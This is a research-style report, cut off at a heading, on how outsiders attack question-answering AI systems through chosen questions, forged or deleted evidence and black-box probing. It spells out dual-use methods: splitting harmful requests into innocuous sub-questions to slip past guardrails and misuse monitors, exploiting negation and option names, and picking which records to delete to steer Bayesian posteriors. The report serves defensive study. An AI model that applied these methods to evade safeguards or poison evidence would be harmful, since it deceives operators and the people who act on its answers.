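# Outside attacks on the questions and evidence given to a question-answering AI

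## How the AI turns a question and evidence into an answer, and where an outsider can interfere

A question-answering AI takes a question and some evidence and returns an answer, often with a probability. The question may be whether a customer wants a refund, whether a pump is about to fail, or whether a command is safe to run on a server. The evidence is the observations, documents or records the system bases its answer on, such as the customer's messages, the pump's sensor readings, or the text of the command. In many uses, a program compares the probability with a cutoff and acts without anyone reading the answer.

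That gives outsiders, meaning people who neither built the system nor run it, a reason to influence it. They can choose the questions, falsify the evidence, or send many inputs and learn from the replies. None of this involves breaking into a computer, because the attacker uses channels that the system must keep open to work. It therefore helps to know first what the system does when nobody is attacking it.

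### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability based on evidence. Suppose a sensor on a factory pump raises an alarm, and the engineers want to know whether the pump's seal has cracked. They know that 10% of such pumps have a cracked seal. This starting probability is called the prior. The sensor raises an alarm for 90% of cracked seals and 20% of sound ones. These two figures are the likelihoods, the probabilities of the evidence under each hypothesis.

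Out of 1,000 such pumps, 100 have cracked seals and 90 of these set off the alarm. The other 900 are sound, and 180 of them set it off too. So 90 alarms in 270 come from a cracked seal:

P(cracked | alarm) = P(alarm | cracked) × P(cracked) / P(alarm) = 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.27 ≈ 0.33

This one-third is the posterior, the probability that Bayes' rule assigns after the evidence. Had the sensor stayed silent, the same sum would have given about 1.4%. The posterior is exactly right relative to the prior, the likelihood and the reading. Nothing in the formula checks whether the reading is genuine. (An engineer who suspected tampering could add "somebody forged this alarm" as a further hypothesis, but then someone has to supply a prior for forgery.)

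### Why a network estimates the posterior

Computing P(alarm) is easy with two hypotheses, but with 30 unknown yes-or-no facts it means adding up more than a billion combinations. For many scientific models, nobody can write down the likelihood, only simulate data from it. The classical workaround, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), draws a long series of samples whose distribution gradually approaches the posterior, and it has to start again for every new dataset. *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) cites fields such as climate modelling and genomics, where analysts may have to solve thousands or millions of these problems with limited computing power.

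An amortized inference network moves the cost to the front. It is a neural network trained to output an estimate of the posterior for any input in one pass. Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues (2026), in *BayesFlow 2*, a paper on a software library for building such networks, set out the training. The computer draws a value θ for the unknown quantity from the prior, then simulates data D that this θ could have produced. The network sees only D and returns a probability distribution q(θ | D). A scoring rule J compares that distribution with the θ that really generated the data, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to improve the average score over many simulated pairs:

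q̂ = the q that minimises the average of J(q(· | D), θ) over pairs (θ, D) drawn from the model

J must be a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that stating the true probabilities gives the best average score. In the pump example, a third of the simulated pumps with an alarm would have cracked seals, so a network that returned one-third for "alarm" would score best. The method is attractive because training the network doesn't require calculating a posterior.

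The weakness is that the training score is an average over simulated cases, so an input that the simulator would produce once in a billion draws contributes almost nothing to it. The network could return almost any number for such an input without hurting its score. Shreshtth and colleagues recall the theorem that neural networks can approximate any continuous function, but it guarantees only that suitable weights exist. Training still has to find them, and it has nothing to guide it in regions without data.

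Kühmichel and colleagues contrast trained networks with MCMC. A converged MCMC sampler returns the posterior of the assumed model, even if that model describes reality badly. A trained network given data unlike its simulations can drift away from that posterior, and its output may no longer match any coherent Bayesian update. The usual calibration checks can miss this failure because they also run on simulated data, so passing them is necessary but not sufficient for a network to be correct.

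This difference between the network's estimate and the exact posterior for the same input is the approximation error. Statisticians mostly treat large errors on unfamiliar data as accidents caused by a simulator that left something out. An attacker can deliberately search for inputs that produce large errors, and researchers have done this to trained inference networks. A network that is accurate on 99.99% of ordinary inputs is an excellent scientific tool, but it may still be an easy target because the attacker can choose inputs from the remaining 0.01%.

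### The Scientist AI predictor

The most ambitious proposal to build a question-answering AI on these lines is the Scientist AI, a design from LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a predictor that works on statements in natural language, each of them true or false. It begins with a prior P₀ over which statements are true. It conditions on a dataset Dₙ of n recorded examples. The target for a query is

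Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y is true | x is true, Dₙ)

and the predictor returns Q(y | x), its estimate of that posterior: the probability of statement y in context x. It can produce the estimate in a single network pass or by averaging over intermediate statements that a second component, the Explainer, proposes as relevant.

Evidence therefore enters through the dataset Dₙ, which is fixed when training starts, and through the context x, which arrives with each query. Someone who slips false records into Dₙ shifts the target Q is trained to match, and a perfectly trained Q would match the shifted target. The design partly addresses this by storing most sources as communication acts ("this author claimed X on this date") and reserving plain factual statements for things like direct measurements and proofs. A planted article then counts as evidence that somebody made a claim. It is hard to judge how well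 this would work, because Bengio and colleagues only list requirements for this step and give no finished algorithm.

A guardrail sits between the predictor and the user. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding code uses Q to estimate how much releasing it rather than withholding it would raise the log-odds of some specified harm (the log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p)). If the increase reaches a threshold, the system returns no prediction.

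The paper's safety argument concerns one danger, that training might produce a predictor with hidden goals of its own. Its central theorem bounds the probability of training a dangerous predictor by the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with a similar training loss, and the factor by which training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues prove this bound, but their case that both numbers are small is an argument from plausibility. They argue that a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries to cause serious harm, and that nothing pushes it towards that pattern because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers.

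The argument mostly doesn't cover attacks by outsiders. Bengio and colleagues exclude cases where people deliberately deploy an honest predictor in harmful ways, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the public announcement, repeats this exclusion. The paper also excludes adversarial queries, prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text that a system reads) and honest mistakes that come from too little data or computation. Its argument requires that nobody has curated the dataset adversarially. Its claim about accuracy is distributional, meaning that overconfident answers become rare among the queries users ordinarily send as training goes on. After any finite amount of training, a predictor may still give overconfident answers to some rare queries.

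These limits are reasonable for a paper about misaligned goals, but an outside attacker does not need the predictor to have any goals. In this argument, "honest" describes only how the predictor forms its answers, so an honest predictor could still receive a question or evidence from an attacker. The guardrail is meant to catch some misuse, but it relies on Q's own estimates of harm, so an input that makes Q underestimate harm would make both the answer and the guardrail less reliable.

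### Typed decision models

The Scientist AI is still a design, but typed decision models, which answer from a fixed set of options and give each a probability, are already on sale. The company TypeSafe AI released the first prominent one, Jev, in early access on 15 September 2026. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviews 28 papers on these models that appeared within nine days of the launch. Tang and Zheng found little new in the components. Jev's clearest gains were in speed and cost, and it remained less accurate on harder tasks.

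A request has two parts, which TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* to its documentation calls the state and the questions. The state is the material to judge, such as an e-mail, a log file or a job application. Each question has an instruction and, in the most common type, a list of options that the customer's software supplies. According to *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), the model gives each option j a score zⱼ and converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of option j is exp(zⱼ/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the options, where T is a constant that makes the distribution sharper or flatter. *When Do Typed Decision Models Work in Transportation* (2026) gives a schematic reply that a controller uses to switch a traffic light with four phases. The reply contains probabilities of 0.08, 0.17, 0.21 and 0.54, the last phase as the choice, and a separate confidence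 score of 0.41.

TypeSafe's founder, Diogo Almeida, writes in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (2026) that the model "can't hallucinate", which is true in the narrow sense that the formula can only return one of the listed options. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) points out that this would be true for any input and any weights, including those of an untrained network. The guarantee limits which options can receive probability but not how the probability is spread among them, so a system can wrongly approve a fraudulent invoice and still return a valid value.

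Customers rely on calibration. TypeSafe trains Jev so that answers with a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), a profile of the company. Customers can set a confidence threshold, the probability above which their service acts on an answer without human review. But calibration is an average over some population of cases, and an attacker's inputs do not come from that population. Tang and Zheng cite an early study of models as judges in which confidence became less informative on adversarial examples, and one of their 28 papers is on prompt injection.

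It is unclear whether Jev's probabilities are posteriors in the strict sense. TypeSafe has not published the architecture, the training data or the reward, so there is no stated prior and likelihood from which to compute the exact answer. Researchers instead compare the model's output with human labels or with other models. Whether the probabilities are true posteriors hardly matters to an attacker, but it matters to a defender because nobody can measure approximation error directly without an exact posterior.

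Outsiders can also interfere with the two designs at different points. If a Scientist AI took queries from the public, outsiders would write the questions. With a typed decision model, the customer usually writes the question and the options, and the outsider's words appear in the state. AI Engineer's profile describes a recruitment marketplace, Jack & Jill, that uses Jev to score 6,000 candidates for each open role and passes the top 2,000 to a second model. The candidates never see the question, but they presumably wrote much of the evidence.

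### What an attacker wants, knows, controls and can afford

Whether a system is secure depends on who is attacking it. A threat model is a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge, control and budget. Much of the vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2.

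The taxonomy lists three attacker goals for AI systems that make predictions: disrupting the service for other people (availability), making the system produce predictions that suit the attacker (integrity), and extracting information about the training data or the model (privacy). It lists a fourth goal, misuse, only for generative systems. This split is slightly awkward for a system that returns only probabilities, because an accurate probability can help a malicious user as much as a paragraph of text can.

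An attacker's access to the model ranges from white-box, where they know its internals, to black-box, where they can only send inputs and read outputs. Vassilev and colleagues call everything in between gray-box, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights. They regard black-box attacks as the most practical, since these use only the interfaces that ordinary users have, and white-box attacks as the way to test a system against the worst case.

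NIST's taxonomy divides an attacker's control into six capabilities. The two that matter most here are query access and control over the data that a finished model receives. The taxonomy uses "poisoning" to mean tampering during training, but in this report "evidence poisoning" means adding, deleting, copying or altering evidence so that the AI reaches the attacker's answer. With a typed decision model, this happens after training. With the Scientist AI, it can happen during or after training, because the predictor's training data are also its evidence.

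AI 100-2 describes reducing the number of queries as the primary challenge in black-box attacks on classifiers, and reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000. That figure may not hold for typed decision models, but if it does, the queries would cost very little. Jev charges $0.042 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so 1,000 queries of 1,000 tokens each would cost about four cents. Money is therefore unlikely to stop anyone with direct access. Someone who reaches the model only through a customer's application can make far fewer queries. A job applicant, for example, may get one attempt per vacancy and may see only an invitation or a rejection.

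Applied to the attackers in question, the four parts look like this:

| | Question writer | Evidence poisoner | Black-box attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Usually an accurate answer that serves a harmful plan | A chosen answer, often one that somebody else will act on | An input that produces a chosen answer, or information about the model |
| Knowledge | Often no more than how to use the service | Which evidence the AI will read, and roughly how it weighs it | Past inputs and outputs only |
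| Control | The choice and wording of the questions | Some of the records, documents or readings | Whichever inputs the service accepts |
| Budget | Sometimes a handful of questions | The cost of forging or planting each item | The number of queries |

An attacker can fit more than one column, because the question writer and the evidence poisoner are defined by what they control, and the black-box attacker by their access. A user who sends hundreds of reworded questions and studies the replies is a question writer with black-box access. A fraudster who resubmits an altered invoice until it passes is an evidence poisoner with the same kind of access. Either could also have white-box access if the operator runs a model whose weights are public. Tang and Zheng count at least fifteen open systems with an interface like Jev's, and an attacker could use one as a surrogate model to practise on before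 attacking the real target.

A defence can therefore work against one kind of attacker and fail against another. For example, a cap on queries hinders a fraudster who learns by resubmitting, but does nothing to stop one who already knows which single document to forge.

### Three ways for the result to be harmful

Suppose a saboteur asks which pumps in a plant are most likely to have cracked seals, and the AI answers correctly, using genuine evidence and sound reasoning. The harm comes entirely from how the saboteur uses the answer, so a more accurate AI makes the harm worse.

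Now suppose the sensor is silent and someone forges an alarm. An exact calculation raises the probability that the pump is faulty from 1.4% to 33%, and the factory takes a healthy pump out of service. More accurate reasoning would not prevent this mistake, because the inference is already correct given the false evidence.

Or suppose the alarm is real, but the record containing it has an odd feature that was absent from the network's training data, and the network returns 2% when the exact posterior is 33%. This inference is wrong because of approximation error, and it is the only one of these failures that a better network would fix.

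A single altered record can do two of these things at once. Write e for the true evidence and e′ for the altered version. The total shift in the answer then splits into two parts:

Q(y | e′) − P(y | e) = [Q(y | e′) − P(y | e′)] + [P(y | e′) − P(y | e)]

The first bracket is the approximation error on the altered input. The second is how much the false evidence would have changed an exact reasoner's answer. If the forged alarm makes the network return 60%, the answer has moved by about 59 percentage points. The network's error accounts for 27 of these, and the other 32 would occur even with exact reasoning. Retraining could remove the 27, but addressing the 32 requires better control over who can write to the sensor log, or a model that takes forgery into account.

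Anyone can do this arithmetic for the pump, but an investigator can't compute P(y | e′) for a predictor that conditions on millions of documents, or for a commercial model with no published prior. If such a system gives a wrong answer, the investigator may be able to show that somebody tampered with a record and still not know how much of the error the tampering explains.

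## Malicious users who write the questions

Some attackers need only permission to ask questions. Many services also let them set the premises and the list of possible answers. Some of these users want a true answer that helps with a harmful plan, while others want a misleading answer to show to somebody else. Those who want a misleading answer may have noticed that rephrasing a question can change the answer.

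### True answers for harmful plans

The saboteur from the pump example gains whatever accuracy the maintenance crew gains, because both ask the same question. A saboteur with time to reach only one pump more than triples the chance of success by choosing one with a posterior of 33% instead of picking one at random. A badly calibrated AI that returned noise would remove this advantage.

Calibration doesn't make the guardrail stop malicious users either. The Scientist AI's guardrail uses the predictor's estimates of harm, and a calibrated estimate is right on average over everyone who might send the same query. If one in 10,000 people who ask about pump seals is a saboteur, and nothing in the query distinguishes the saboteur from the rest, the correct estimate of harm is at most about one in 10,000. A guardrail loose enough to let the engineers have the answer will also let the saboteur have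 it.

### Tasks split into harmless-looking questions

A careful malicious user also avoids asking any single question that would reveal the plan. Many harmful tasks can be split into parts that chemists, programmers or plant engineers ask about every day, so checking each question separately doesn't show how the parts fit together.

Suppose a guardrail withholds any answer that raises the log-odds of harm by 1 or more, and a user asks ten questions whose answers each raise it by 0.3. All ten answers pass, but together they raise the log-odds by 3. This multiplies the odds by about 20, raising a risk of one in 1,000 to about 2%. To catch this, the guardrail would have to compare the user's position now with that of someone who had received none of the answers. Showing it the earlier answers would not be enough by itself, because it would still compare releasing the next answer with withholding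 it, and that difference is still 0.3.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the attacker who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. The attacker's questions to ChatGPT included whether fireworks were legal in Arizona.

The problem already had a mathematical form by then. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, distinguished two kinds of attacker. A "security adversary" wants the model to produce a specific forbidden output, as in a jailbreak, where the attacker gets a model to ignore its safety training. An "inferential adversary" wants to know something, and doesn't care whether any single reply looks forbidden. Success for an inferential adversary is therefore a change in belief. If p₀ is the probability the attacker gave the correct answer to a forbidden question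 beforehand, and p₁ the probability afterwards, the leakage is

p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

A rise in the attacker's confidence in an answer from 10% to 90% scores 0.9 × ln 9, or about 1.98. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold but scores only about 0.02, because the attacker still doesn't believe the answer.

Glukhov and colleagues had a small model put sub-questions to a larger one whose inputs and outputs were filtered. The target questions were multiple-choice items on hazardous biology and chemistry that the filter flagged when they were asked directly. With Mistral-7B as the attacking model, splitting the biology questions produced an average leakage of 0.95 and set off the filter 0.34 times per attack. For an automated jailbreak, the figures were 0.43 and 1.15. The gap was smaller for chemistry, and not statistically significant with that attacking model.

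The proposed defence caps the expected leakage of each answer at some ε. The total leakage over k answers is then at most kε, plus a term for how much the answers depend on each other. The system can enforce the cap by returning the real answer with probability t and a blank otherwise, where t is ε divided by the most that any question could leak. If the worst question could leak 2 units and the designer will tolerate 1 unit over ten independent answers, then ε is 0.1 and t is 0.05, so honest users would get a blank 19 times out of 20.

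Glukhov and colleagues also prove that no mechanism of this kind can avoid the trade-off. An honest user can learn at most ε plus an allowance, which is small when the user's question is close to a forbidden one. A biologist working near a dangerous subject therefore loses the most, while someone asking about train times loses little. The scheme is far from being a practical defence, because nobody can list every forbidden question and every attacker's prior beliefs, but the trade-off itself has held up well.

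### Judging a user's questions together

Later researchers mostly gave up on guarantees and measured how well a detector does when it reads a user's questions as a group. Brown and colleagues first needed questions hard enough that an attacker would want a strong model. They generated 4,800 candidates and kept only those that strong models could answer, safety-trained models refused and weak models got wrong. This left 50 in biology and some more in cybersecurity. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. When a weak model split the questions up and assembled the replies, accuracy rose to 50.6%. On harmless questions, splitting did worse than asking directly, so the gain seems to come from avoiding refusals.

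The researchers measured detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one (random guessing scores 0.5). A standard safety classifier reached 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on the parts of split tasks. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76. They then kept each user's 30 most suspicious prompts, out of up to 400, and had a model read them together. With a 70-billion-parameter model, AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. With the small retrained classifier, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the extra context helps mainly when the model can interpret it. Attackers can still increase false alarms by burying their questions among many ordinary ones.

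*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tracks what a user has obtained, regardless of what the user claims to want. Experts first list the components that each known type of attack requires. After every session, a model marks which components the AI's answers supplied, and the system adds them to a running inventory for that user. The system raises a flag once the inventory includes a set share of the components of any one attack. Repeated or irrelevant sessions add nothing to the inventory.

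On 336 test scenarios, a detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6% of the attacks. One that compressed the user's history into its 20 most suspicious messages caught 72%, and Magnet caught 75%. Most of the improvement thus came from looking across sessions. The inventory made a larger difference when the attacker flooded the history with copies of one session. With 25 copies, the compressed history caught 43% and Magnet caught 66%. However, Magnet can only recognise attacks that experts have already broken down, and Isak and Dressman assume that the attacker uses only one account.

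Monitors also have to detect misuse in time to stop it. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) ran 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. In each harmful transcript, they marked the stretch from the agent's first harmful commitment to the completion of the task. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 on split tasks, but every monitor was poor at raising its first flag inside the marked stretch. Timing probably matters even more for a question-answering AI, because an operator may be able to halt an agent halfway through a task but can't take back an answer that the user has read.

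### Conditional answers quoted without their premise

Malicious users can also exploit a predictor that answers queries of the form Q(y | x), because the user writes x. The predictor takes x as true, whether or not it is, and estimates what follows.

Let x be "the filters at the town's waterworks failed last month" and y be "the tap water is unsafe". Suppose P(y | x) = 0.9, P(y | not x) = 0.1 and P(x) = 0.01. The predictor correctly answers 0.9. The probability that the water is unsafe is

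P(y) = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.009 + 0.099 = 0.108

A user who tells the town that an AI put the risk at 90% has quoted a genuine number but overstated the risk more than eightfold. Even a reader who knew that the premise was only 1% likely could not work out the right figure, because P(y) could lie anywhere from 0.009 to 0.999 depending on P(y | not x), which the user never asked for. The obvious fix is for the service to return P(y) and P(x) with every conditional answer. This requires two more estimates and won't stop anyone from cropping a screenshot, but a sceptical reader could ask to see the missing numbers.

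Typed decision models have a less visible version of the same problem. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026), a benchmark for these models, defines a multiple-choice answer as the distribution over the options *given that one of them is right*, so the list of options is itself a premise. Suppose the evidence about a missing payment makes an honest mistake 90% likely, fraud 9% and theft 1%. If the user leaves "honest mistake" off the list, a coherent model returns 90% for fraud. The service could mostly fix this by requiring a catch-all option such as "none of these".

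People do go to some lengths to borrow authority in this way. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted a supposed expert community in Israel, whose website carried misattributed academic work and a "sovereignty" index that flattered Russia. The campaign seems to have reached few people. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two more campaigns, one from Russia and one from Iran. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Much of what the centre published appeared to be original research by local staff who did not know whom they were working for. This is fairly close to the waterworks case, because honest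 work was presented under a dishonest label. But these campaigns relied on forgery and false identities, so they are evidence that people want to borrow authority, not that they do it by misquoting probabilities.

### Wording and option names

A posterior is the probability of a proposition, so two questions that mean the same thing must have the same posterior, and the posteriors of a statement and its negation must add up to 1. A defender can therefore detect approximation error without knowing the exact posterior. If a model returns 0.80 for a statement and 0.45 for its negation, the total is 0.25 too high, so at least one answer must be off by 0.125 or more.

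JevBench applies 50 such laws to 240 synthetic cases from fields such as finance, recruiting and security. The material being judged stays the same while the questions change, and a model passes a test if it comes within 0.05 of what the law requires. Feng ran 21 open models on a fixed subset of 1,200 tests. Overall scores ranged from 56.5 to 83.9 out of 100. The average was 74 for the laws on rewording, translation, typing errors, reordered options and similar changes.

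The model did much worse on negation. When a template turned a yes-or-no question into its opposite, the probabilities for the two versions added up to 1 in only 7% of tests. In 87% of the failures, both probabilities were on the same side of one half, so the model leaned towards accepting both the statement and its denial, or towards rejecting both. Negations in more natural language passed 42% of the time. A user who wants a "yes" may therefore only need to choose between asking a question and asking its opposite.

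Ordinary accuracy tests would not have shown this, because accuracy varied by only seven percentage points among the 14 models built on text-generating networks, while their consistency scores ranged from 64.2 to 83.9. Measuring consistency is not enough on its own either. A dummy model that ignored its input and spread probability evenly scored 89.4, higher than any real model.

Feng chose the rewrites in advance and wasn't trying to break the models, so a user who can pick the wording should be able to shift the answers more than these averages suggest. Jev was not among the 21 models, and the evidence on it shows smaller effects. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which used Jev to grade other models' answers, found that its decisions changed in none of 96 repeated requests and in four of 48 paraphrases. When four candidate answers were shown in four different orders, Jev picked the same one each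 time for 87 of 100 prompts, but its confidence varied by 0.10 on average, which is enough to move an answer across a confidence threshold.

Option names have a larger effect on Jev. Each option has a short name and a definition. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* swapped only the definitions, so "yes" carried the definition that had belonged to "no". A model that follows the definitions would choose the same definition under its new name. On 1,200 questions about invoices, agent logs, security alerts and customer complaints, the open model Laya switched definitions 76.9% of the time and Jev 32.5%. With "0" and "1" as the names, the same swap changed only 6.5% of Laya's decisions and 2.1% of Jev's. Laya's AUC with yes/no names fell from 0.94 to 0.23, far below chance, so it was ranking cases in reverse and changing the threshold could not have corrected the ranking.

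The researchers suggest using neutral names and putting the meaning in the definitions. This works for questions with two options. But when they gave Laya questions with three to sixteen options and replaced the names with letters, 52.4% of its decisions changed and its accuracy fell from 56.4% to 27.8%. Training on randomised names, which they also suggest, looks more promising for long lists. *Cross-Primitive Consistency in Jev* (2026) tested another approach on three sizes of JevK5, an open model with the same interface. It froze the main network and trained a small add-on to correct the scores, which made answers more consistent across question formats without hurting accuracy.

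A service can also ask each yes-or-no question both ways round, average the two results, and treat a large gap between them as a warning. This doubles the number of queries, but the extra cost is small at Jev's prices.

These attacks only work if the attacker writes the question or the options, so a job applicant who only supplies a CV to be judged can't use them. They are available to an employee who sets up a company's approval system, or to anyone who writes a question to get a printout showing a high probability.

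### Malicious users in the companies' own reports

The best record of who malicious users are comes from AI companies, although it concerns general-purpose models, which often worked as agents and did much more than answer questions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. In one, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them Ukrainian, and used AI at every stage from reconnaissance to sorting the stolen data. The company picked its most notable cases, so they are weak evidence of how common such misuse is. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025, but that total includes bans for every kind of violation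 of its terms.

A request reveals little about its purpose, because the same knowledge of a company's systems can serve both extortion and legitimate security work. One attacker who broke into companies and extorted them also claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the victims for reporting security flaws.

Other details make it harder to judge users by their history. Members of one criminal group stole customers' access keys for AI services, and Anthropic found that an attacker used one of these keys for about three weeks. During that time, the harmful requests would have been recorded in an innocent customer's history. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers may use different companies' models at different stages, in which case no single provider has the whole history.

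### Refusal, less detail and user histories

Refusing to answer is the simplest response, and it works against a single blatant question. But when the answer is a probability, it is easy to overlook that a refusal can also reveal information. Suppose the guardrail withholds an answer only when it would reveal a cracked seal. A saboteur who asks about ten pumps and gets nine numbers and one refusal knows which pump to attack. (Glukhov and colleagues propose random blanks, which avoid this problem because they don't depend on the answer.) To be safe, the refusal has to cover the whole topic, but then the maintenance crew can't get answers either.

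Giving less detail works when honest users need less of it than attackers do. A plant could tell the public how many of its pumps have suspect seals without saying which ones, and a worried neighbour would lose very little. But the maintenance crew needs the same detail as the saboteur. An attacker may also be able to rebuild the detail from several coarse answers, such as the count in each building. Giving less detail is the wrong remedy for conditional answers, because missing detail is what makes the number misleading.

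Of these measures, only judging the user's history is aimed directly at split tasks, and its test results are encouraging. However, it requires a service to store and analyse months of questions from people who have done nothing wrong, and toxicologists and security testers will look more suspicious than most users. Attackers can also spread their questions over several accounts, though identity checks would make this harder.

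False alarms are the bigger problem because attackers are rare. Magnet's published scores imply that about 95% of its flags were correct. If half of the test scenarios were attacks, it wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the harmless ones. At the same rates, on a service with a million users, of whom one in 1,000 is an attacker, Magnet would catch 750 attackers and flag about 36,000 honest users, so only 2% of its flags would be correct. Banning flagged users automatically would be indefensible. A flag could still prompt a closer look at a user's logs, if the operator can review that many.

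## False or missing observations when the inference itself is exact

An attacker who can't choose the question may still be able to change the evidence. Exact reasoning doesn't protect against false observations, as with the forged pump alarm, or against missing ones.

Suppose a town wants to know whether a well is contaminated, and starts from even odds. It receives four independent test reports, each right 80% of the time. Three are "contaminated" and one is "clean". A report is four times as likely to be right as wrong, so each "contaminated" multiplies the odds of contamination by 4 and each "clean" divides them by 4. The odds are now 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. Then someone adds three forged "clean" reports. These divide the odds by 64, which leaves odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 0.20. Anyone who trusted the 80% figure and saw those seven reports ought to answer 0.20.

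The attacker could also reach 0.20 by deleting the three "contaminated" reports, which leaves a single "clean" one. Altering a report has a larger effect than deleting one, because it removes a "contaminated" report and adds a "clean" one at once. Changing two of the original four from "contaminated" to "clean" lowers the probability to 0.06. But deletion is harder to notice, because every remaining report is genuine and checking them one by one finds nothing wrong.

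### The weighted posterior

In the well example, all reports count equally. In a real dataset some observations matter far more than others, and the attacker wants to know which. Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, describe the attacker's options by giving each observation Xᵢ a whole-number weight wᵢ. The result is a weighted posterior:

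π_w(θ | X) ∝ π(θ) × p(X₁ | θ)^w₁ × p(X₂ | θ)^w₂ × … × p(Xₙ | θ)^wₙ

Here θ stands for the unknown quantities, π(θ) is the prior and p(Xᵢ | θ) is the likelihood of observation i. A weight of 1 leaves the observation alone. A weight of 0 deletes it, because anything to the power 0 is 1, and a weight of 2 counts it twice. The attacker has a budget B for the total number of changes:

|w₁ − 1| + |w₂ − 1| + … + |wₙ − 1| ≤ B

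A second limit restricts how often any one observation may appear. Both limits represent the attacker's wish to avoid detection. The formula covers only deleting and copying genuine records, so an attacker who can also invent records has more freedom than these results suggest.

Now let h(θ) be the conclusion the attacker cares about. For the well, h is 1 if the water is contaminated and 0 if it isn't, so the posterior mean of h is the probability of contamination. The effect of a small change in one weight is

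∂E[h] / ∂wᵢ = Cov(h(θ), log p(Xᵢ | θ))

with the covariance taken over the current posterior. Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, prove this under mild conditions, and the reason is fairly intuitive. Raising wᵢ a little shifts posterior probability towards those values of θ that make observation i more likely than average, and away from the rest. If those values also tend to have a high h, the mean of h rises. If they have nothing to do with h, the mean stays where it is, however strange the observation looks.

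For the well, the covariance for a "clean" report is p(1 − p) × ln(1/4), where p is the current probability of contamination. This is −0.08 at p = 0.94 and −0.22 at p = 0.8, so the same report has almost three times the influence once p has fallen to 0.8. A change has the most influence when the posterior is near one half. A ranking of observations by influence therefore becomes outdated as the attack proceeds. In both papers, attacks that ranked the observations only once, at the start, did clearly worse than attacks that kept updating the ranking.

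Both teams estimate the influences from posterior samples, so the attack works on any model that an analyst can fit by MCMC, including models whose posterior has no closed form.

### Experiments on real datasets

Carreau and colleagues had the attacker specify a complete target posterior, then searched for the data weights that brought the actual posterior closest to it. One test used 404 records of Boston house prices to estimate how the number of rooms affects price. The untampered data gave a coefficient of 3.2. Thirty deletions and copies, about 7% of the data, lowered its posterior mean to 0.8. The attack removed expensive houses with many rooms and cheap houses with few. The estimated effect of a house's age barely changed because the target posterior kept it where it was, so an analyst who checked the other coefficients for tampering would have found little sign of it.

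Another test used data from a microcredit trial with 16,560 Mexican businesses. The original estimate was that microcredit reduced profit by 4.71, with a 95% credible interval (the range that holds 95% of the posterior probability) that just included zero. Changing 20 records, or 0.12% of the data, turned this into an estimated gain of 6.28, with an interval from 0.02 to 12.43. However, the original result was inconclusive, and the new interval barely excludes zero.

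Most attackers don't need to specify a whole posterior. Naveiro and colleagues let the attacker specify only the quantities of interest, such as the mean of one coefficient. They tested this on 152 soil samples from the banks of the river Meuse. In the untampered data, frequently flooded sites had more zinc, with a coefficient of 0.42 and an interval from 0.18 to 0.66. A regulator might restrict building on such land, so a developer would have a motive to hide the link. Deleting 20 samples reduced the coefficient's posterior mean to 0.05, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.30.

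Naveiro and colleagues also ranked the sites by how strongly each seemed to support the flooding effect, and only 8 of the 20 deleted sites were among the top 20. Deleting the top 20 instead left the coefficient at about 0.27, with an interval still above zero. Which deletions are effective depends on how flooding, elevation, distance from the river and location interact in the model, so someone who looked only for missing extreme samples would probably not spot the pattern.

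Leaving the other quantities free means that the attack can change them too. In a simulated regression with two strongly correlated predictors, pushing one coefficient from 2 to 0 also moved the other from −0.8 to about 0.7. A defender who knew roughly what the second coefficient should be might suspect an attack. A separate attack on the same data was designed to widen the posterior without moving its mean, and it raised the variance of the coefficient from 0.014 to more than 0.2. An attacker might use this against a service with a confidence threshold, since it could push cases into human review without making any answer look wrong. However, both simulated attacks changed up to half of the 200 observations, which is conspicuous.

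### A decision reversed from other counties

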